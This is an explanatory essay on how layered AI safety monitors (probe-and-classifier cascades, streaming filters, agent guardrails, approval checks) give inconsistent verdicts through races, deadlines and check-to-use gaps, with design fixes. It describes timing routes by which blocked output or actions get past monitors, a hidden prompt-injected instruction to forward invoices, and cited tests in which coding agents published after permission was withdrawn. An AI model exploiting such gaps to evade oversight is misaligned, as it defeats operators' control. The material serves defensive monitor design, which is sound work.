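# Nondeterminism and Race Conditions in Layered AI Safety Decisions

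## What a layered safety decision is, and how timing gets into it

Companies that run large language models use monitors, in addition to the model's own refusals, to stop dangerous requests. Monitors are separate programs that examine what a user sends, what the model writes back or what an AI agent is about to do, and can block it. A large service often runs several monitors that differ in speed, cost and accuracy. A layered safety decision is the single decision that software makes by combining their outputs.

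The same input does not always get the same decision. One monitor may return its result too late to be used, an engineer may have updated another since the last time, or a busy server may process the text slightly differently. Explaining why the system allowed a message on Tuesday after blocking it on Monday requires finding out which of these happened, and the system may have kept no record of it if its engineers didn't plan for that question.

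### Tiers, cascades and streams

Cost is the main reason for having more than one monitor. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out that checking every conversation with a second language model as capable as the first could double the bill. Their alternative is a probe, a small classifier that works on the guarded model's activations, the internal numbers that the model already computes as it processes text. A probe costs almost nothing to run, but earlier designs performed poorly on input unlike their training data, such as very long prompts, so the Google DeepMind team combined a probe with a language model. The probe gives each prompt a score. The system passes prompts that score at or below a lower threshold, flags those at or above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to the language model for a decision. In their tests on requests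 for help with cyberattacks, the language model checked fewer than 10% of prompts, and the combination missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone.

Each monitor in such a system is a tier. In a cascade, a tier that uses little compute checks everything and passes only suspicious cases to a tier that uses more. The verdict is the whole system's final decision on one input or action: allow, escalate or block. *StepSafe* (2026) presents a monitor for AI agents with similar outcomes. Before each action runs, the monitor returns Continue, Ask or Stop, and Ask pauses the task for a clarifying question. A block may not be obvious to the user. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, when a classifier fires on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, the request falls back to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability.

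Most chat products stream their responses, sending text to the user while the model is still generating it. A monitor that checks the output therefore has to work on unfinished text, and the user may read the objectionable part before the monitor blocks it. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* shows that an intervention cuts the response off, after a single word in the sample, and returns a refusal code in place of the normal end marker. The timing of a verdict matters as well as its content, because a block after two pages lets the user read far more than a block after two words.

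### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of one cascade, which guards its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) developed it through three designs.

They began with a single exchange classifier, a language model trained to judge a response together with its prompt. It assesses the prompt first, then checks the response as it is generated, a batch of tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time. One flag stops the rest of the response. This worked better than separate classifiers for input and output, but it used 50% more computation.

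The second design was a two-stage cascade. A classifier about a third the size of the main one read all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a second stage that used more compute. A flag from the small classifier leads only to a second look, so the team could set it to flag weakly suspicious traffic without annoying users. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to passing a request up to a manager. Together with other improvements to the software and models, the change reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it still had to read everything.

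In the final version a probe takes over that first reading. It watches every exchange as the model generates, and when its score crosses a threshold the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The final score combines both:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Each z is a raw score, higher for more suspicious text. Cunningham and colleagues ran this version for a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, in which the system processes real traffic but its verdicts do not take effect. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the computation that the single exchange classifier had needed.

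The formula has a timing problem, though Cunningham and colleagues do not treat it as one. The probe's score arrives with each token and takes almost no extra compute. The classifier is a separate model that a server has to call, and until it replies there is no z_classifier to put into the sum. Cunningham and colleagues give no rule for a reply that comes late or never. They do report that, during development, bugs in the infrastructure around the classifiers were as effective as deliberate attacks, and they conclude that reliable infrastructure is a security requirement.

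### Which of OpenAI's monitors can hold things up

OpenAI lists a longer set of layers in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. These include the model's trained refusals, three kinds of real-time monitor, and later review of suspicious accounts. In higher-risk uses, classifiers on the model's activations pause the text stream while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. A second monitor, which looks for an agent acting outside its instructions, runs asynchronously, meaning alongside the agent's work without making it wait. It can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI warns that "harmful actions can occur before it intervenes". The third monitor scans all conversations in two tiers, first with a fast classifier for the topic and then with a reasoning model that blocks high-risk responses. OpenAI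 does not specify whether the text is held until the reasoning model finishes or is already being sent to the user.

The response to a detection also depends on the product. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), when the misalignment monitor pauses a task, ChatGPT or Codex, the company's coding agent, may ask for the user's review, while on other surfaces, such as the programming interface, the task stops. The first outcome is an escalation, as defined above, and the second is a block.

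OpenAI also starts with checks that need little compute when it monitors its own staff's use of its models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a sequence of activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, after which people respond.

### One message, two verdicts

None of these companies has published the timings of its tiers, so the example here is an invented system. It has a fast screen that answers in 10 milliseconds, a second classifier that usually takes 200 milliseconds, and a reviewing model that takes 4 seconds. The spread is realistic. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compared the delay that different safety checks for robots added per task. A purely rule-based check added almost none, checks that made a single call to a fine-tuned model added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds,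 and designs with more elaborate model reasoning added roughly 8 to 23 seconds.

In the invented system, all scores run from 0 to 1. The fast screen sends any message that scores 0.30 or more to the second classifier, which blocks at 0.70 or more, allows below 0.50, and sends anything in between to the reviewing model. The second classifier has 500 milliseconds to reply and misses that deadline in 2% of calls. When it does, the system lets the assistant begin its answer and sends the message to the reviewing model, which can still cut the answer off. The designers chose this so that users would not stare at an empty screen for four seconds.

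A user now asks how to get past the lock on a second-hand phone, and later sends exactly the same message again.

| Time since arrival | First sending | Second sending |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | Fast screen gives 0.40 and passes the message on | Fast screen gives 0.40 and passes the message on |
| 210 ms | Second classifier gives 0.80; the system blocks | No reply yet |
| 510 ms | | Deadline passes; the answer starts to stream and the reviewing model starts work |
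| 640 ms | | Second classifier gives 0.80; the system ignores it |
| 3,500 ms | | The answer is complete |
| 4,510 ms | | Reviewing model decides to block, with nothing left to stop |

The first verdict is a block and the second is, in effect, an allow. Every monitor gave the message the same score both times it looked at it, and every monitor that judged the message classified it as one that should not pass. If missed deadlines are independent, the probability that two sendings of this message get different verdicts is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 4%. On real servers, slow replies tend to cluster when load is high, so the user might see no difference for weeks and then several in an hour.

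### Three causes, and one that looks like them

Nondeterminism means that the same recorded input can give different results on different runs. The phone question shows one source of it, the order of events. The second classifier's reply and the end of its 500 milliseconds were in a race, and the message did not determine which would come first. A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on the order or timing of events that the design does not control. The same run had another race, between the reviewing model and the end of the answer. If the answer had been longer, the user would have seen it break off after four seconds of streaming. Several monitors can run at once without a fault, provided that the verdict is the same whatever order they finish in.

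Changes in state between runs are a separate cause of different answers. A monitor's answer depends on its version, its thresholds and what the system has stored about the user, all of which can change while the message stays the same. Anthropic notes on a help page that it updated a biology classifier on 6 August 2026, so the same question sent the day before and the day after might have been checked by different versions. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can set a stricter refusal boundary for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. One person can therefore get two answers to the same question if their flag changes in between. Operators often want this variation, but it becomes a problem for an investigator when nobody recorded which version and which flag applied.

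The third cause is the arithmetic inside the model. Computers store most fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In the standard 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A language model performs billions of such operations, and the hardware may group them differently depending on factors such as which other requests it is processing at the time. The resulting differences in the score are usually tiny, but they matter when the score is close to a threshold. In the invented system, a message that scores 0.7000001 is blocked, while one that scores 0.6999999 goes to the reviewing model.

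In a cascade, a tiny difference in the first score can decide whether a response is stopped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system using the formula from Constitutional Classifiers++ sends an exchange to the classifier when the probe score reaches 1.0 and flags it when the final score reaches 2.0. Suppose also that the classifier would score this exchange 4.0. With a probe score of 1.001, the final score is 0.55 × 1.001 + 0.45 × 4.0, about 2.35, and the system stops the response. With a probe score of 0.999, the classifier doesn't run and the response continues, at least until a later token pushes the probe score over its threshold. This can happen in any cascade with this design, but Cunningham and colleagues did not measure how often it happens in Anthropic's system.

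Deliberate random sampling can look like any of these from outside. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random to make the text more varied. Designers can turn this randomness off by always taking the most probable token, or repeat the same draws by fixing the random number generator's starting value (so long as the underlying arithmetic also repeats). Sampling enters a safety decision in two places. The assistant may write a different answer the second time, so an exchange classifier judges two different texts, and different verdicts are not evidence of a fault. A monitor that is itself a language model may also sample its own reasoning and conclusion. *StepSafe* formally describes the monitor's output as a draw from the model's probabilities.

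### Accurate on average, different case by case

An accuracy figure counts the mistakes in a run but doesn't show which cases they fell on. Suppose the invented system ought to block 1,000 messages that all behave like the phone question. In each run it wrongly allows about 20 of them because of a missed deadline, so each run is 98% accurate. But they are mostly a different 20 each time, and about 39 verdicts change between two runs. A second system never misses a deadline but wrongly allows the same 20 messages in every run. It is also 98% accurate, and its verdicts never change. A developer who compares the two by accuracy will rate them equal, although an investigator can reproduce every mistake of the second system and hardly any of the first. In general, if two runs of an allow-or-block system each get a share e of cases wrong, the share of verdicts that differ between them can be anything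 from zero to 2e.

The problem is even harder to see when flags are rare. At a flag rate of 0.05%, a system flags 500 exchanges in a million. If a second run over the same million flagged 500 entirely different ones, the flag rate would be the same, and the two runs would still agree on 99.9% of exchanges. There is no reason to think that Constitutional Classifiers++ behaves like this, but the flag rate in the paper could not rule it out, and Cunningham and colleagues report no figure for agreement between repeated runs. Anthropic tells developers in its documentation that sending a refused request to the same model again "usually results in another refusal", but does not say how often. Since the model may write a different answer on the second attempt, a changed outcome could come from sampling as easily as from the monitors.

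## Making each check finish before the action it guards

In the second run of the phone question, the reviewing model decided to block the answer about a second after the user had received all of it. A more accurate model would not have changed the outcome, because the system did not wait for the verdict before sending the answer. Designers can run a check before, during or after an action, and that choice determines whether the verdict can still stop the action.

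A check that runs before the action delays it by the check's full running time, and the action can't start until the check passes. A check that runs alongside the action adds almost no delay, but it can't undo what the action has already done when the result arrives. A check that runs after the action adds no delay, but it can only lead to a repair, such as an alert, a correction or a suspended account.

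A check designed to run alongside an action can in practice work like one that runs afterward. If the check takes 200 milliseconds and the action takes 50, a system that starts them together will always get the verdict after the action has finished.

### What common tools do by default

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software library for building agents, includes checks called "guardrails". An input guardrail examines the user's first message. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, it runs in parallel with the agent by default, so the agent may already have run tools when the guardrail triggers. Developers can change one setting to make the guardrail finish before the model starts, which OpenAI suggests for those who care more about safety and cost than speed.

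The library also has guardrails for individual tools, which run before and after every call. They cover only the functions that a developer has wrapped as tools. They do not cover OpenAI's hosted tools or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and applying patches to files. Shell commands are among the most dangerous things an agent can run, so a developer who relies on tool guardrails needs another check for them.

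Two large cloud services check streamed text before sending it unless the customer chooses otherwise. One of them, Amazon Bedrock, by default holds back one or more chunks of the response until its scan is complete, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. In its asynchronous mode, it sends each chunk immediately and scans in the background, so a detection blocks only the chunks that follow. AWS doesn't support masking sensitive information in this mode, presumably because a service can't mask a phone number it has already sent.

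Azure OpenAI has the same two modes. Microsoft promises in *Content filtering* that the asynchronous filter will send its signal within about 1,000 characters of the violation. That is roughly 170 English words, enough for a password or a short set of instructions. Because the limit is in characters, a developer can't tell from it how many seconds the user will have to read the text. When Zarfati (2023) introduced the filter in *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*, Microsoft planned to offer it only to approved customers. Microsoft's *Content streaming* now lists it as available to all customers, and recommends it only for applications that can remove text after displaying it.

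The asynchronous filter's messages also include check_offset, the character position up to which it has finished checking, counted from the start of the prompt. An application could display only the text before that position. This would bring back most of the delay that the asynchronous mode was meant to avoid, but the developer could do this only for some users, such as those under 18.

NVIDIA chose the opposite default for NeMo Guardrails, its toolkit for adding checks to language models. When a developer enables checks on streamed output, the user receives each chunk of 200 tokens before the check on that chunk runs, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. Setting stream_first to False makes the check run first, so the user never sees blocked text but waits for a check on every chunk.

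NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports one small timing test. Across 20 requests to GPT-4o, the first token took an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming in the default order and 3.68 seconds without streaming. The test did not include streaming with the check first, which has to wait only for the first chunk and its check, so the difference does not measure the delay from checking first.

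### One guardrail and two outcomes

Suppose an agent can read and send email, and its developer has left the input guardrail in parallel mode. A user pastes in a document with a hidden instruction to forward some invoices to a stranger. The guardrail detects this after 200 milliseconds every time. The agent's model is a little faster on the first run than on the second, because the server is less busy. (All the numbers are invented.)

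| Time since arrival | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Guardrail and agent start | Guardrail and agent start |
| 150 ms | Agent calls the email tool | |
| 180 ms | Mail server accepts the email | |
| 200 ms | Guardrail triggers; the run stops with an error | Guardrail triggers; the run stops with an error |
| 250 ms | | The email call would have started here |

The guardrail gave the same result at the same moment in both runs, and the user saw the same error. An investigator who looks only at the guardrail's log will conclude that the system blocked the request twice, but the invoices went out on the first run. If the email call is equally likely to start at any moment between 150 and 250 milliseconds, the invoices will go out in about half of all runs.

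Blocking mode removes the race. The agent would start at 200 milliseconds, and for a harmless document it would call the email tool at 350 or 450, which is 200 milliseconds later than before.

There is a cheaper solution, which is to let the agent work while the guardrail runs and hold back only the tool call. If the agent is ready to act at time t, and the required checks finish at times g₁ to gₙ, the extra wait is

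wait = max(0, max(g₁, …, gₙ) − t)

This comes to 50 milliseconds on the first run and nothing on the second. The guardrail and the agent can still finish in either order, but the order no longer decides whether the email goes out. The price is some wasted computation on requests that the guardrail then rejects. In OpenAI's library a developer could probably build this for function tools by making the tool's own guardrail wait for the result of the input guardrail. (A check that never answers would hold the action forever, so the system also needs a deadline and a rule for what to do when it passes.)

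### Holding back irreversible actions

An agent may take hundreds of steps in a task, and waiting for a slow reviewing model at each one would make the agent unusable. Most steps don't need to wait. When an agent edits a copy of a file inside a sandbox, an environment isolated from the outside world, the system can discard the copy if the reviewing model later blocks the edit.

Undoing actions this way can be fast. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers on the security of agents that run code. One design it covers saves and restores an agent's state within a few milliseconds by recording only what changed. Another wraps the agent's actions in reversible units, and its developers reported that every rollback succeeded in their own tests.

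A rollback restores the system's own files, but it can't recall an email, a payment or any other request that has left the sandbox. Some actions that look reversible are not. An automatic process may install a code change on customers' machines before an engineer reverts it, and a user may copy a displayed paragraph before the application deletes it.

The system can let the agent read, plan and edit inside the sandbox while the checks run, and queue any action that affects anything outside it. It releases a queued action only when every required check has passed. The designers have to sort actions by their arguments as well as by tool, since the same shell tool can list a folder or delete it. When they can't tell whether an action can be undone, the safe choice is to treat it as irreversible and queue it.

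Rashidi describes two flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that allowed actions to run before a check had finished. Anthropic has since fixed both. The check was the user's answer when Claude Code asked whether they trusted a newly opened project. The first flaw, in versions before 1.0.111, let Claude Code run the project's code before the user had accepted. The second let a malicious project send out data, including the user's Anthropic access keys, before the user had confirmed trust. The owner of a leaked key can only cancel it and get a new one.

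Checks after the action are still useful because they can catch what earlier checks missed and stop an error from spreading. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, suggest that a browser agent could look at the page after each step and ask a language model whether the result matches what the agent intended. They note that each check needs another look at the page and another model call, and that the model's judgement can vary from run to run. Relying on that judgement would add another source of nondeterminism.

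### The check-to-use gap

A check can finish before the action it guards and still fail to protect anything if the thing it checked changes in between. The interval between the check and the action is the check-to-use gap. Security engineers call this problem "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. In the standard example, a program checks that a user may open a file, an attacker makes the file's name point to a different file, and the program then opens the different file by that name.

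Jiang and colleagues give a precise condition for web pages. Let s_c be the state of the page at the time of the check and s_u its state at the time of use, and let Bind(a, s) be whatever the action a refers to in state s. The agent is vulnerable when

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

For example, an agent may decide to click at a certain position because a "Continue Reading" button is there. If a subscription box then appears over it, the same click lands on "Subscribe Now". The second half of the condition matters because pages change all the time, and most changes don't affect the agent's next action.

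Lilienthal and Hong's *Mind the Gap* (2025) is the first study of this problem in language-model agents. They built a test set, TOCTOU-Bench, from the 97 tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, in which agents handle banking, travel, office work and Slack messages. Removing the tasks about prompt injection and those that needed fewer than two tool calls left 66. They then reviewed the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand and labelled 56 tasks as vulnerable, because an early call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call relied on it being unchanged.

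They tried three defences, each at a different stage of the agent's work:

- Prompt rewriting changes the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- State integrity monitoring uses GPT-4o to label every pair of tools that could form a risky sequence, and halts the agent when it is about to complete one. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those that the agent actually planned.
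- Tool fusing merges the two calls of a risky pair into one, so that the model doesn't stop to think between them. In the Slack tasks the average gap fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of executed trajectories (the sequences of steps the agent carried out) with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a fall from about eight to about five, which is too few to show much. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, which are 83% of the total. One possible explanation is that the final test counted only what the monitor detected, since a monitor that finds 14% of 55 vulnerable plans would find about eight, or 12% of 66. In that case, the true share was far higher than 12% before the defences and probably far higher than 8% after them. The shorter gap is the more convincing result, because Lilienthal and Hong measured it directly.

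Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. All ten failed on at least some of them. Layout changes caused errors in the agents that click at screen coordinates, but not in three that select elements by their identity in the page's code. Those three still failed when the content changed. In a typical task, the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was processing its next step.

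Their defence records changes to the page while the agent plans and checks for any immediately before the agent acts. If it finds any, it cancels the action and alerts the user. They added it to a sample agent from OpenAI and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Every case went wrong at least once without the defence, and none did with it. A warning in the agent's instructions made no measurable difference. The defence added less than 0.05 seconds per step. It also reacts to harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, so the user may get a lot of alerts on a busy page.

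A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained, compared with about 10 seconds of planning before. Jiang and colleagues think an attacker would find this gap hard to exploit, but they don't claim to have closed it, since browsers offer no way to check a page and click on it in a single step.

Databases can combine the check and the write into one step, and *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. The researchers tested 16 operations that an agent might perform on a company's computer systems, such as deleting a file or granting someone access, and deliberately made a change at the worst moment. When the software checked the conditions first and wrote to the database in a separate step, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe, the same as with no check at all, because every change arrived after the check had read the old state. Such collisions would be much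 less common in real systems, but a separate check gives no protection when they occur.

Zheng and colleagues then put the condition in the write itself, as in "promote this snapshot only if it is still marked as validated", so the database tests the condition and makes the change as one indivisible operation. This produced no unsafe writes in 3,520 attempts on the conditions they had specified, and took a median of 0.19 milliseconds.

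A common alternative is to compare version numbers and refuse to write if the record has changed in any way. In these tests it was as safe as the condition check, but it blocked 80% of the harmless changes, such as a new entry in an audit field, while the condition check blocked none. However, the condition check covers only what somebody thought to write down. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards outside the written conditions, the check missed all five.

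They also found that the version number has to come from the software that read the record. When they used the number the model had copied into its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models often copied it wrongly and the wrong number occasionally matched the new version.

All these experiments concern checks that an agent or its tools make on the outside world. The argument also applies to safety monitors, although none of these studies tested it there. In the invented system, the reviewing model takes four seconds. If it is reviewing a command that runs a script, the script can change during that time. A slower, more careful tier leaves more time for such changes, and designers usually send it the actions that matter most.

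### Binding an approval to what the monitor checked

One way to protect a slow verdict is to attach it to a hash of the exact content that the monitor examined. A hash is a short string that a program computes from data. Changing a single character of the data changes the hash, and with a modern hash function it is practically impossible to find other data with the same hash.

The system first freezes the proposed action, including all its arguments, and computes a hash of it. The monitor then examines the frozen copy. If the monitor approves, the system stores the approval with the hash. Immediately before the action, the component that carries it out computes the hash again from what it is about to run, and refuses to proceed if the two hashes differ.

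In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) work this out for human approvals, and the same record would suit a monitor. In their design, the final component checks the pending action against the approval's hash, the policy version and the path the workflow took. Any later change to the content invalidates the approval. If the reviewer edits the content before approving it, the record holds hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and only the result can run. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design on artificial workflows and records of past decisions, so its performance in live use is unknown. They leave out continuous streams, which have no finished object to approve.

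Two tool calls that list the same arguments in a different order can have exactly the same effect, but their hashes will differ. The system therefore has to convert each call to a standard form before hashing it. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) requires that calls with the same effect have the same standard form and that the form preserve any difference that matters for security. It also recommends rejecting a call when its meaning is ambiguous.

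A matching hash proves only that the hashed content is unchanged. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 published security flaws, all since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the product then ran. For example, one product showed the user a command without some of its arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval. An OpenClaw user could approve a command that ran a script by name, and the approval still held after somebody rewrote the script. A hash of the command alone would not have detected this, because the command was the same.

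| What goes wrong after the check | Does a hash of the call detect it? | What does |
|---|---|---|
| The amount or recipient in the call changes | Yes | |
| Somebody rewrites a script that the call runs by name | No | Including the script's contents in the hash |
| A price or account balance changes | No | A condition tested as part of the write |
| The owner withdraws the approval | No | Looking up the approval as part of the write |
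| The agent contacts the service directly | No | Keeping the password or key out of the agent's reach |

Santos-Grueiro tested the case of withdrawn approval with coding agents that fixed a bug and then published the result. The owner withdrew permission after the agent had read it. When the publishing service checked only that the target was unchanged, agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published without permission in all 12 runs. When the service also looked up the permission in the same step, none did. On a separate set of services, Santos-Grueiro found that the full monitor took on average less than a millisecond longer than a more direct authorization check, in an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

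A system can look up the approval in the same step as the action only if it controls both. If separate services control them, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a reservation that covers only that exact action, works once, and expires after a set time. The other service uses up the reservation as it makes the change. If the owner withdraws the approval before then, the reservation remains valid until it expires. A shorter expiry time makes it less likely that the service will act on a withdrawn approval, but more actions will fail because their reservations expire before the service can use them.

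The condition in the last row of the table is the hardest to meet in practice. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run shell commands with access to the user's credentials. Such an agent can act without going through the component that compares the hashes.

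## Combining the tiers' answers so that arrival order does not matter

Only some rules for combining the tiers' answers give the same verdict regardless of arrival order. An order-insensitive rule takes almost no computation, but it can't make up for a missing answer, so the designers also have to decide what the system does when a tier misses its deadline.

### Five common rules

Suppose the invented system sends the phone question to the fast screen and the second classifier at the same time. Each allows scores below 0.50 and blocks scores of 0.70 or more. The fast screen scores the question 0.40, an allow, and usually answers first. The second classifier scores it 0.80, a block.

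If the system acts on the first answer it receives, it allows the message unless a busy server delays the fast screen until after the second classifier has replied, in which case it blocks the message. This rule also leaves most decisions to the fastest monitor, which is often the least accurate.

If any block wins, the system blocks in both cases, provided it waits for both answers.

Another rule averages the scores that arrive by the deadline. With equal weights, scores of 0.40 and 0.80 average 0.60, which is above a threshold of 0.55, so the system blocks. The order of the two scores makes no difference as long as both arrive in time. If the second classifier misses the deadline, only the 0.40 is left and the system allows.

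The rule that a later tier overrides an earlier one is ambiguous. Designers usually mean that the slower, more careful tier's answer should be final. But a programmer may store the verdict in one variable and overwrite it with each new answer, so the program uses whichever answer arrives last, regardless of tier. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) points out that overwriting a variable makes a program's final state depend on the order of its inputs. The program should instead store each tier's answer separately, wait for all of them, and use the one from the highest-ranked tier.

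A system that refuses a request when any check blocks it can also cancel the remaining checks after the first block, because they can no longer change the verdict. Traefik's *Parallel LLM Guard* describes this in a gateway, the software that passes requests from users to a model. The gateway runs all its guards at once, so the user waits only as long as the slowest guard takes. If a guard blocks the request or returns an error, the gateway cancels the others and refuses the request. It forwards a request only if every guard passes it, so the order of the answers can't turn a refusal into a pass.

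The order can still change what the user sees. A block produces the web error code 403 (forbidden), and a guard's failure produces 500 (server error). If one guard blocks and another fails within a few milliseconds of each other, the user's software receives the code for whichever happened first. Many programs automatically retry after a 500 but not after a 403. Developers can also write a separate message for each kind of block, so a user who sends the same text twice may get two different explanations.

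| Rule | Can arrival order change the verdict? | The stated reason? | The record of answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer wins | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the system drops later answers |
| Any block wins, after all have answered | No | No, if the system reports every block | No |
| Any block wins, and the first block cancels the rest | No | Yes | Yes |
| Average of the scores received by the deadline | Yes, if a score can arrive too late | Yes | Yes, if the system drops late scores |
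| Last answer to arrive overrides the others | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the system overwrites earlier answers |
| Highest-ranked tier overrides the others, after all have answered | No | No | No |

If the gateway cancels a guard, that guard leaves no score, so an investigator can't tell whether it would have blocked the request too. To measure how often the guards agree, an operator could let them all finish on a random sample of blocked requests.

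The same problem with reasons arises in access control, the software that decides who may open which file. A message on the OASIS mailing list for XACML, a standard language for such rules, discusses policies in which any one of several rules can decide the outcome. A decision can carry instructions, such as an order to notify the file's owner. If the software may evaluate the rules in any order, it returns only the instructions of the deciding rule it reaches first, so identical requests can produce different instructions. XACML also has ordered versions of these policies, which avoid this by fixing the order of evaluation.

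A combination rule can make the result independent of arrival order only if the answers themselves don't depend on timing. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* warns that checks that change the input can race when they run in parallel. For example, if one check masks phone numbers while another looks for personal data, the second may run on the text before or after the masking. NVIDIA recommends running such checks one after another.

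### Taking the strictest answer

The rule that any block wins extends easily to three outcomes. Let allow be 0, escalate 1 and block 2. If the tiers give the answers a₁ to aₙ, the verdict is the strictest of them:

V = max(a₁, …, aₙ)

The program doesn't have to collect the answers first. It can start at 0 and replace the current value with max(current value, new answer) each time one arrives. Three properties of the maximum make this safe:

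- It is commutative: max(a, b) = max(b, a). The order of arrival doesn't matter.
- It is associative: max(max(a, b), c) = max(a, max(b, c)). Two servers can each combine some of the answers, and a third can combine their results.
- It is idempotent: max(a, a) = a. If the network delivers a reply twice, the verdict stays the same.

A sum counts a score twice if it arrives twice, so it is not idempotent. On a computer it isn't exactly associative either, as the rounding example with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 showed. A program that averages scores should therefore keep one score per tier and add them in a fixed order.

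*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies the same principle in AgentBound, a framework for checking an agent's actions before they run. AgentBound ranks three outcomes by strictness and uses the strictest one returned, so no other component can override a denial. It also collects the instructions attached to the answers, which avoids the XACML problem because the complete collection is the same whatever order the answers arrive in. However, the collection is complete only if every component finishes, so a system has to choose between gathering all the reasons and cancelling the remaining components early.

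Cancelling the tiers that are still running is safe only after a block, because one of them could raise an escalation to a block.

In a cascade, the system must also distinguish a tier's request for a second look from an escalation to the user or a human reviewer. If the fast screen's request counted as a 1 in the maximum, the second classifier could never clear the message, because max(1, 0) is 1. The request should instead add the second classifier to the list of tiers that must answer, and the maximum should include only answers from tiers that help determine the verdict. The verdict then depends on the complete set of answers, not their order.

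Invalid scores can make even a maximum depend on order. A faulty classifier may return NaN ("not a number"), and any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. As a result, in Python, max(NaN, 1) returns NaN but max(1, NaN) returns 1. A test such as "block if the score is at least 0.7" also fails to block when the score is NaN. The program should check each score before using it and treat an invalid one as a missing answer.

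### Why a system can block early but not allow early

If only the fast screen has answered, with an allow, the maximum so far is allow, but the verdict may change once the other tiers answer. The CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity"), which Hellerstein and Alvaro explain in their article, describes in general terms when a program can act on incomplete information like this.

"Keeping CALM: When Distributed Consistency Is Easy" compares two tasks that a group of machines might share. The first is finding a deadlock, a circle of programs in which each waits for the next. A machine that finds such a circle in the information it has can report the deadlock at once, because no further information will remove the circle. The second is finding garbage, meaning stored objects that no program can reach any more. A machine that sees no path to an object can't safely delete it until it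 has all the other machines' information, because one of them may have a record of a path.

A program P is monotonic if more input never removes anything from its output. For any sets of input S and T,

if S ⊆ T, then P(S) ⊆ P(T)

According to the theorem, a program can give consistent results without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. Coordination here means waiting or exchanging messages to establish that nothing else is coming. The original proof covered a particular kind of database program. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the result to other kinds of input and output, and to tasks with several permitted outputs.

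Neither work discusses safety monitors, but the same reasoning applies to them. "Some tier has blocked" is like the claim that a deadlock exists. Once true, it stays true, so the system can act on it immediately. "No tier has blocked" is like the claim that an object is garbage. The next answer can make it false, so the system can allow only when it knows that every required tier has answered.

Hellerstein's example of an election shows what goes wrong when silence counts as an allow. Three people are voting for one of two candidates, and the first two votes are split. The software can safely announce that there is no winner yet, because the third vote will add to that statement without contradicting it. But if the software announces "no winner" as the final result, the third vote can contradict it.

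A running maximum works the same way. If its current value means "allow so far", later answers can only make it stricter, and the property holds. A system that counts a missing answer as an allow treats that same value as final permission and sends the user the text, which a later block would contradict. Counting a missing answer as a block also breaks the property, because a late allow can contradict it, but that mistake is usually easier to correct.

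Hellerstein uses "commitment" for an irrevocable decision, such as closing the polls early, that rules out some possible results. A deadline for the tiers' answers is a commitment. The verdict then depends on which answers arrived before the deadline, so the combination rule can no longer guarantee the same result every time.

The system also needs a record of which answers to wait for. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe an online shopping cart whose updates can reach the servers in any order. When the customer checks out, the browser sends a list of all the updates it has made, and each server waits until it has processed everything on the list. A safety system can attach a similar list of required tiers to each message. Without this list, a program that takes the maximum of whatever has arrived can't distinguish between all three tiers allowing a message and two allowing it while the third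 has yet to answer.

### Why the system needs a deadline

Waiting for every answer would make the verdict independent of timing, but a crashed tier never answers. The system can't distinguish a crashed tier from a slow one, because it has received nothing from either.

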